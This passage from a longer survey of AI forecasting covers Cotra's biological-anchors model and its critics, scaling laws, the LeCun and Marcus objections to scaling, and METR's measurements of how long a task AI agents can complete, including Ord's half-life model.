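Even a ratio of 2 is probably too high for judging the dispute over takeoff. Christiano first suggested that, if Yudkowsky won, observers should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as they gave Christiano. He withdrew the recommendation when a reader called it far too strong, and noted that each man had thought about the question for only a few hours. Suppose an observer believes there is a one in four chance that the 16% and 8% forecasts followed from the two theories of takeoff, and that otherwise both theories implied 12%. The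 theories then gave the result average probabilities of 13% and 11%. The ratio falls to 1.18, and an observer who began with 50% confidence in Yudkowsky's theory moves only to 54%.

Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything a system had managed. Thirty-five points was just enough for gold, so if one more problem had been hard, the same AI systems might have missed it and Christiano might have won. But the result was still surprising by the expectations of 2021, and it surprised others besides Christiano. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, had predicted in 2021 that by July 2025 AI would score 30% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

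AI reached the gold-medal standard in mathematics sooner than Christiano had predicted, but it passed through the intermediate stages he had described. By April 2024 a combination of two programs had solved 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, against 25.9 for an average gold medallist. That July a Google DeepMind system reached the silver standard for the whole contest, and gold came a year later. Christiano had expected AI to pass through the human range gradually on many tasks, and thought Yudkowsky's view implied a quick jump from much worse than people to much better. Christiano held two separate beliefs, that powerful AI was some way off and that it would come smoothly, and the bet mainly tested the first. After the result, one reader of the original post remarked that people had tended to conflate the two, and that he had lost track of which models had produced the disagreement.

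## Cotra and Yudkowsky on dating AI from the brain's computation

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mainly about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive, while Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when. Her 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, starts from the human brain, which proves that general intelligence is possible and uses an amount of computation that people can roughly estimate. She asked when a developer could afford enough computation to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method assumes that developers can get general ability by buying enough computation, and it uses the brain to estimate how much they need, though Yudkowsky thought the brain was almost useless for this.

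When Cotra (2020) announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of her inputs were provisional and asked readers not to share the main graphs on social media. The report still became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s.

### From the brain to a training requirement

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition. Cotra first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. She adapted her estimate of the brain's computing speed from a report by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, whose central estimate was about 10^15 FLOP per second.

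The simplest comparison is with the computation one brain does as a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP per second for 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds, that comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra called this kind of comparison an anchor, and this one is the lifetime anchor. She used a higher figure than this product. Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report gives about 10^27 FLOP as the anchor's starting figure and 10^28 as its median after adjustment. Cotra adjusted upwards partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low requirement would also have implied a substantial chance that a system trained with as much compute as AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, would be transformative, which seemed wrong.

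The evolution anchor is the total computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. It treats evolution as a search that eventually found the human brain. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Her median estimate for the total was about 10^41 FLOP, or roughly 6,000 FLOP per second for each animal over 500 million years.

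Cotra put most weight on three neural network anchors. These assume a model that does about as much computation per second as the brain, with as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as today's networks would have at that rate. Larger models need more training examples, and she used past experiments to estimate how many this one would need. Yudkowsky later quoted her figures as 10^16 FLOP per second, about 3 × 10^14 parameters and 10^13 examples.

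How much compute each example takes depends on what Cotra called the effective horizon length. This is how much experience the model must process before anyone can tell whether a change to it made it better or worse. Someone who predicts the next word learns within a second whether the guess was right, but someone who plans a research programme may wait years. Cotra measured the horizon in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the time a model needs to process as much data as a person does in a second. Multiplying the three quantities gives

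training compute ≈ 10^16 × 10^13 × H = 10^29 × H,

where H is the horizon in subjective seconds. A horizon of one second gives 10^29 FLOP, 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) gives 10^32, a million seconds (12 days) gives 10^35, and a billion seconds (32 years) gives 10^38. This product leaves out Cotra's adjustments and her uncertainty about each input, so it only roughly matches her central estimates. She considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

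The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed but sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome. It uses a horizon of years because evolution gets feedback on a genome only after an animal has lived for some time.

| Anchor | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 to 1,000 seconds) | 10^32 | 15% |
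| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (1,000 to 1 million seconds) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (1 million to 1 billion seconds) | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

These figures are from Epoch AI. Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. The estimates differ by a factor of 10^13, which shows how little people agree on what it means to "train" a brain.

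### When developers can afford it

Cotra then projected how much compute a developer could buy and how efficiently algorithms would use it. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She also expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to a limit of 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. She based that limit on earlier megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

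For each year, the model gives the probability that affordable compute has reached the requirement. That probability was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

Anyone can repeat the calculation from a later starting point. Take a training run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Suppose that the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, then grows 15-fold a year. The time until it reaches a requirement R is

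t = ln(R / (5 × 10^26)) / ln 15.

The table gives the answer for three requirements and three growth rates. The rate of 10.7 is a measured average for recent years, and 3.6 is roughly what Cotra had expected. A later part of this section explains both.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Years at 15x a year | Years at 10.7x | Years at 3.6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 10^36 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 16.7 |
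| 10^41 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 25.7 |

At 15-fold annual growth, even the evolution anchor is only twelve years away. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by ten months, so two people whose estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of a million would differ by only five years about when AI arrives. At 3.6-fold growth, they would differ by almost eleven years. The figures in the first column are slightly too late by Cotra's definitions, because she stated her requirements for 2020 algorithms. After five years of threefold annual progress in algorithms, a FLOP in 2025 is worth 243 of hers, which takes about two years off each figure.

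Growth this fast probably can't last, mainly because of its cost. If the starting run cost $500 million and the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, a developer must spend 3.8 times as much each year to use five times as much compute. The run that meets the 10^30 requirement would cost about $21 billion, which a large company might pay. Meeting the 10^36 requirement would cost $19 trillion, and meeting the 10^41 requirement would cost about $5 quadrillion, about 50 times the world's annual output.

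Spending would reach $300 billion, about 1% of US output, in a little under five years. If it stops growing there, the 10^36 requirement takes 10.9 years to meet rather than 7.9, and 10^41 takes 19.3 rather than 12.2. If algorithmic progress also slows at that point, halving requirements only every 2.5 years, the two requirements take 20 and 41 years. The biological estimate matters again in this case, because each factor of ten in the requirement adds four years. A forecast that AI will arrive soon therefore depends on the requirement being low enough to meet before spending levels off.

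Such a trend has broken before. OpenAI's analysis "AI and Compute" reported very fast growth in training compute. Epoch AI later found that the analysis had overestimated the growth, and that there was evidence the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it.

### Moravec's forecasts and Yudkowsky's reply

The roboticist Hans Moravec had been using estimates of the brain's computation to forecast when AI would arrive since the 1970s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalled comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, and estimating the brain's computation at about 10^12 operations per second. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he raised the estimate to 10^13 and forecast human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast.

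Moravec based the later estimates on the retina, the part of the nervous system whose computations scientists understood best. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he reasoned that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes 10^14. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec expected cheap machines to have that much power in the 2020s. But in *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines with that much power to start rivaling human intelligence in 2050.

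Moravec's last figure for the brain is within a factor of ten of Carlsmith's, although an instruction is not exactly equivalent to a FLOP. His hardware forecast was also good. Yudkowsky (2021) reports in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that supercomputers reached 10^13 operations per second in 2008, two years earlier than Moravec had predicted. But human-level AI did not follow, so the computing power he forecast did not determine when it would arrive.

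Yudkowsky wrote his essay as a series of imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need to build one with a given level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first of these. Even if his figure for the brain was exactly right, it was the amount of computation that natural selection, a very strange design process, had needed. He could not infer from it how much human engineers would need in 2010 with the knowledge they would then have.

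Yudkowsky tried to show that the comparison proves too much by applying it to energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once someone can supply a computer with 20 watts. People reject this argument because they know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky thought Moravec's comparison looked more reasonable only because people know much less about how brains use computation and nothing about how the first AGI will use it. Brains and chips also compute differently. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and compensate by working in parallel, while a chip can carry out a billion steps one after another. Some tasks that take neurons a great deal of computation therefore take chips very little.

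Yudkowsky thought Cotra had corrected Moravec's most obvious omission without fixing his method. Moravec had counted the computation needed to run a brain, and Cotra added the computation needed to train one. But just as Moravec couldn't have known in 1988 that AI would come to depend on enormous training runs, he argued, Cotra couldn't know what it would depend on in 2040. Yudkowsky also objected to her allowance for better algorithms, which halved the compute required every two to three years. That rate amounts to a roughly 50-fold gain between 2006 and 2021. If better algorithms only save compute, a researcher using the methods of 2006 should have been able to reproduce any AI system of 2021 with about 50 times the compute it used. Yudkowsky thought this absurd, because in 2006 networks with many layers didn't work, however much compute people gave them.

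The example supports a narrower conclusion than he drew from it. A multiplier makes sense while researchers improve a method that already gets better with more compute, but not when they replace one that doesn't. Cotra's forecast therefore depended on the methods of 2020 getting better with more compute and staying in use. Yudkowsky doubted this. He suspected that the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to her brain-sized model and trained with the techniques of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

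He also accused Cotra of predicting what forecasters always predict, that human-level AI is about 30 years away. He called this pattern Platt's law, after the writer Charles Platt. Cotra's estimate was exactly 30 years from the date of her forecast.

### Karnofsky's soft upper bound

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, had made much of this criticism before Yudkowsky did. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he wrote that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra's model describes, and that compute was probably not the only obstacle. He therefore thought her method couldn't pinpoint a date, but could still show which dates would be surprising.

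On Cotra's projections, developers could afford by 2060 to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take enormous computation to attempt even once. They would also have had 40 years to find better methods. Karnofsky would be at least mildly surprised if nobody had built transformative AI by then. He put the chance of it being built at at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. These estimates are loose, and he could sympathise with anyone who put the chance by 2060 between 25% and 75%.

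Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, used this reading to answer Yudkowsky. He quoted Cotra's statement that once one route to transformative AI becomes affordable, somebody may take that route or any cheaper one. If the brute-force route works, the date when developers can afford it is a soft upper bound, and the absence of transformative AI after that would be surprising. A new method could only bring AI sooner. Cotra did not rely on this argument alone, because missing data or regulation could cause delays, and she treated her result as a rough central estimate.

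Yudkowsky had raised the same point in his imaginary conversation with Open Philanthropy. He had predicted that new methods would make Cotra's estimate too high, but had also denied that it was an upper bound. His opponent asked him to choose between these claims. He conceded that there was "some justice to that" and replied that Cotra's anchors provided very little information about when AGI would arrive. He also thought her dates were too late, but that view did not depend on the anchors.

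Karnofsky's bound holds only if something close to existing methods would produce transformative AI given enough compute. Yudkowsky considered that probably false and Karnofsky considered it "tentative and probably true", but neither could show from the biology that he was right.

Karnofsky's answer about the 20 watts also relied on AI's past progress. He said he would take an energy anchor seriously if AI had steadily improved with the energy used for computing, had become roughly as capable as an insect at about an insect's energy use, and was now approaching the brain's. He thought computation had such a record and energy did not. This defends Cotra better than the brain's existence alone, because it gives a reason for choosing computation over energy. But it also makes the brain less important, because if the case for computation rests on how AI has improved with more of it, a forecaster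 could extrapolate from AI systems and leave the brain out.

Karnofsky rejected Platt's law as a criticism, since past forecasts did not fit it closely and his own median was 40 years away. He also defended Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 by noting that most people in 1988 would have said human-level AI was nowhere in sight. If it arrives between 2025 and 2040, Moravec will have been much closer than they were. That comparison of dates is fair, but Yudkowsky objected to the argument, which could be bad even if it produced a nearly correct date.

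Some readers doubted the bound because training needs more than compute. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply pointed out that a huge supply of text already existed for training language models, and that nobody knew what the equivalent would be for the abilities that would make AI transformative. Another commenter answered that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend another $1 billion to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to build the data and practice environments. That would solve the problem if people knew what data to make, but would help much less otherwise.

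### What later data did to the forecast

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast earlier, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and seen AI progress faster than she expected. She has since shortened her timeline again. Her new probabilities were roughly five times those of her 2020 model, which had given about 5% by 2028 and about 10% by 2031 or 2032, but they were for a milestone well short of transformative AI.

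Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023 to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved its median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox used data from Epoch AI to compare Davidson's inputs with what had happened since 2020. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander applied the comparison to Cotra's original report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He reports that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold, with compute itself growing 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold.

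At Cotra's rate of 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would have grown about 600-fold over five years. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, or 140,000-fold in total, which would have taken nine years at her rate. Most of the error came from algorithms. Cotra had expected their efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it tripled each year, a difference that compounds to a factor of 65 over five years. The error about compute itself was less than a factor of four. She and Davidson had been close on spending and prices, but had not accounted for developers also running their training for longer.

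Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. She relied mostly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a halving time of two to three years instead, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative task. Over five years, her rate gives about a 4-fold gain, the paper's rate 13-fold, and the measured rate 243-fold. Alexander explains the gap between the last two figures by citing later research, which found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the gains.

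When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the median moved to 2030. Alexander considers this a success for the method, since correcting two inputs produces a forecast like those many experts now make. But this agreement is weak evidence for the method, because the same rapid progress has influenced both the new median and the experts' forecasts. Crox could also check only how fast effective compute grew, since nobody can check how much of it transformative AI requires until someone builds it.

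Alexander also argues that the shortest training horizons can be ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, and are still not AGI. He relies on METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, for measurements of how long a task they can complete. Cotra's horizon, by contrast, was the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model had helped. A model can learn mainly from quick feedback, such as predicting the next word, and go on to complete tasks that take hours, so long tasks may not need long training horizons. In that case, Alexander's evidence supports one of the low anchors instead of excluding it. Cotra had moved towards this view by 2022.

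Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. Alexander found that by early 2026 no new kind of method had replaced deep learning, and that progress had continued along measurable trends. Yudkowsky had warned that forecasters can't graph improvements in knowledge, and this was the input that Cotra got most wrong. But she got the size of her multiplier wrong, whereas he had expected a change that no multiplier could describe. Judged by current forecasts, he was right that her dates were too late, but he had offered no calculation that a reader could have used to find better ones.

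The analyst Marius Hobbhahn had criticised Cotra's model for using single values instead of ranges for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. This made the model too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast, mainly because it used a fixed value for one input that Cotra had barely researched.

Newer forecasts still use effective compute but rely less on biology. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updated a model that predicts when AI will become so good at coding that a leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI. The original version of the model sets the effective compute required by extrapolating METR's measurements of task length, rather than by estimating the brain's computation.

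### Training runs beyond the lifetime anchor

Training runs passed the raw lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP years ago. Google's language model PaLM used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, and Grok 4 used an estimated 500 times the raw figure. Neither model was transformative. Whether AI has also passed Cotra's adjusted median of 10^28 FLOP depends on how one counts improvements in algorithms. The median is 20 times larger than Grok 4's run, but she stated it for the algorithms of 2020. At the measured rate of algorithmic progress, Grok 4's run was worth about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, twelve times her median. At the slower rate she had assumed, it was worth only about 2 × 10^27, about a fifth of her median.

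If the measured rate is right, it is hard to argue that the methods of 2020 needed only about 10^28 FLOP to produce transformative AI. This hardly affects Cotra's forecast, because she gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. Removing it and scaling up the other weights raises the medium-horizon anchor's weight from 30% to 31.6%. The faster growth in effective compute, by contrast, moved her dates decades earlier.

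There are several possible reasons why 10^24 FLOP were enough for a person but not for PaLM. The brain may do far more useful computation than 10^15 FLOP per second, in which case every anchor based on its speed should rise. Or evolution may have done much of the training before birth. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply wrote that a human brain is already highly optimised at birth, so a child's experience is only the last part of its training. The genome and evolution anchors are meant to count the earlier part.

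Current AI systems may also learn much less efficiently than children. If so, a better method could need far less compute than the higher anchors imply, and developers could use it without waiting for larger data centres. By Carlsmith's estimate, Grok 4's training run already used as much computation as 500 childhoods.

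## LeCun and Marcus against the view that larger language models suffice

Cotra's forecast depended on AI continuing to improve as developers gave it more compute. The best evidence for this came from language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in large amounts of text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that these models' prediction error falls smoothly with scale. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen extrapolated from such results in his essay "The Scaling Hypothesis", describing intelligence as simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a large enough scale. He argued that a small network relies on memorised or superficial patterns, but that hard and varied problems can force a large one into real learning.

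Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus think that larger language models will not be enough. They can accept Kaplan and colleagues' measurements of how well models predict text and still reject Gwern's conclusion about what models would be able to do.

### What the scaling formula predicts

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

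L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average prediction error. For each prediction, the error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too small a model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

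Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more data. DeepMind used roughly the same compute to train Gopher and Chinchilla, but divided it differently between model size and data. The table shows the loss the formula predicts for each, and the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model with that loss assigns to the correct next token.

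| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 13.6% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| Chinchilla with ten times as much of both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 16.3% |
| Unlimited parameters and data | – | – | 1.69 | 18.5% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had favoured larger models and less data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their result was biased because they extrapolated from the early stages of training runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Chinchilla's revised formula also became less accurate at predicting the loss of large models from smaller ones as the gap in compute between them grew.

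Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave most of the question unanswered. The third row of the table has a hundred times the compute of the second and half the loss above the floor, but nobody can tell from a rise of two percentage points in a probability whether a model will be able to prove theorems. A forecaster must also assume which abilities come with a lower loss. The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* accepted that larger models would be useful but expected them not to be smarter than GPT-3 in any new way, and to stay weak at abstract reasoning. The Olympiad gold medals of 2025 count against that expectation, though the models that won them differed from GPT-3 in more than size.

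### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues argued in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" that some abilities are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted them. On multi-digit arithmetic, for example, models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply. If this is right, the loss can fall smoothly as models grow while abilities appear unpredictably.

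In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. The model has improved steadily, but a graph of its scores shows what looks like a sudden leap. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, much of the suddenness disappeared. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition networks by choosing strict enough scoring methods.

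Their reply explains the jumps better than it helps forecasters. People often need the whole answer to be right, so an all-or-nothing score can be the one that matters. A forecaster needs to know a model's accuracy on a specific task to predict when it will pass the threshold, and the loss doesn't show this because it is an average over every kind of text.

### Why LeCun and Marcus expect a limit

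LeCun thinks predicting text is the wrong thing for AI to learn. At Brown University (2026) in April, he said he wants AI to have a world model, so that it can plan by trying out possible actions in the model and choosing those that lead towards its goal. He would train it on images, video, sound and scientific data. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* gives V-JEPA 2, a system trained on video, as an example of his approach. A JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture) predicts a compressed description of the missing part of a scene instead of every pixel, so it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

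Defenders of scaling reply that a system may have to model the world to predict what people write about it. One of LeCun's examples supports them. In a podcast with Lex Fridman in January 2022, he said that no text explains that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly, having learned from text what he said they could not. LeCun can still say that describing a push in words is much easier than controlling a robot arm, and that robots provide the better test.

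Marcus objects that neural networks don't reliably learn abstract rules. In experiments described in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he trained a simple neural network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. Because every example ended in 0, the network copied the other digits of an odd number but still put 0 at the end. A person sees that the output equals the input and applies that rule to any number. A computer program does the same by using a variable that can stand for any value. Marcus thinks that AI will reason reliably only if developers combine neural networks, which are good at recognising patterns, with symbolic components that store facts and apply rules exactly.

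A larger training set would include odd numbers and fix this particular failure. Marcus expects that some cases will always fall outside the training data, while Gwern expects a network with enough varied training to find the general rule. LeCun and Marcus also disagree about the remedy. LeCun thinks neural networks can learn abstraction if developers change what the networks predict, so the success of hybrid systems would support Marcus but not LeCun's proposal.

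### How errors compound

In talks since 2023, LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to fail at long answers because of how they produce them. A model writes one token after another, and each depends on those before it. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer beyond the reach of any correct ending, that these errors are independent, and that no later token can repair one. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

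P = (1 − e)^n.

By the same arithmetic as in the ten-token example, a model with a 1% error rate per step gets 37% of 100-step answers right, but only 0.004% of 1,000-step answers. This looks discouraging if the error rate stays fixed, but halving the error rate doubles the number of steps the model can complete half the time, which is about 0.69/e, where e is the error rate per step.

The argument also fails if a system can detect and repair its errors. The table shows how often a system with a 1% error rate succeeds if it repairs a given share of its errors before they do damage.

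| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Success still declines exponentially in the table because some errors always get through, but reliable checks can prevent this decline. Suppose a programming agent runs a perfect test after every ten steps and repeats those steps if the test fails. If each block of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, the agent always finishes a 100-step task eventually and needs only about 111 steps on average.

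The dispute therefore depends on whether AI systems can recognise their mistakes in time. Programmers can test code and mathematicians can check proofs by computer, but business plans are harder to check. LeCun's argument remains strong for actions that nobody can undo, such as breaking a glass, because a system would have to predict the damage before acting.

### What METR measures

METR has produced the best-known measurements of AI on long tasks. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR pays specialists to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR could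 not get valid timings for 29% of its 228 tasks and uses an expert's figure for those. AI agents, which are language models equipped with tools, attempt each task several times. METR then fits a curve for each model:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success at a task that takes a person t minutes, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can manage, not how long it can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that when agents succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

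Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. A year later Claude Opus 4.6 reached 11 hours and 59 minutes on a revised set of tasks, about twelve times as long. If a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, that likelihood would have had to fall by a factor of about twelve. Such a fall is consistent with the compounding formula but contradicts any forecast that treated the error rate as a permanent property of language models. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth they measured mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

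The exact rate of growth is uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, so an early rise in the horizon through that range took less improvement than the same multiple would take elsewhere. Extrapolations are even more uncertain. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four kinds of growth curve to the data about equally well. One curve gave a range of mid-2031 to late 2033 for when the horizon would reach 125 years, and another gave a range of mid-2028 to early 2032.

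METR has repeatedly warned that its tasks are becoming too easy. In March, METR (2026) explained that its set contains no task longer than 30 hours and that its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In October, Nguyen and Fithian treated Mythos as the last point on the chart.

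### Ord's half-life and Claude Opus 4.5

METR's data seem to directly test the compounding argument, since they show how success declines as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate would then decline exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life. An agent that succeeds at half of one-day tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-day tasks. Ord explained this pattern by supposing that a long task is a series of subtasks and that failing any of them fails the whole task.

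Ord's model also predicts the 80% horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. It should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this gives 19 minutes, and METR reported 15. But Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit the model. Its 50% horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours and 49 minutes (289 minutes), from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's result was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

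On longer tasks, the curve fitted to Opus 4.5's results declines more slowly than LeCun's argument about compounding errors predicts. The model's 50% and 80% horizons imply that β is about 0.58. At twice the 50% horizon, METR's formula therefore gives a success rate of 40%, where a constant hazard gives 25%. The short 80% horizon seems to support LeCun, because Opus 4.5 was unreliable at tasks far shorter than the longest it could do, but it comes from the same fitted curve.

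METR estimated both numbers by fitting one curve to every result, so a few failures at very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. When METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both of the largest changes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be 188 minutes and its 80% horizon 54 minutes, close to the 60 minutes that Ord's model would predict. Moss, by contrast, argues that METR's 80% horizons overstate current ability about tenfold. The figure of 27 minutes is therefore too uncertain to refute Ord's model by itself.

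Hamilton (2026) gave Ord a better reason to change his mind. He refitted the data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), in which s sets the timescale. The hazard is constant when κ is 1 and falls during a task when κ is less than 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, mostly 0.6 to 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. He suggested that κ is lower for people because they are better at correcting their errors, but added that METR's curve fitted the data about as well. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the hazard probably falls. He remained puzzled by Opus 4.5, whose κ was close to that of other models despite the unusual gap between its horizons.

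A falling hazard across the whole set of tasks does not necessarily mean that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. Ord pointed out in 2025 that the same pattern appears if some tasks are simply harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on 30% of tasks and 10 hours on the rest, and its hazard is constant within every task. It would succeed at about 50% of tasks that take 289 minutes and 80% of tasks that take 27 minutes, matching the results for Opus 4.5. The agent mostly fails at the harder tasks early, so the longer tasks it completes are mostly of the easier kind.

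Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this is possible for any METR curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. If two attempts at the same task usually end the same way, much of the variation lies between tasks. In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Independent slips of equal probability could not produce this pattern, so many of the failures are predictable failures at particular tasks.

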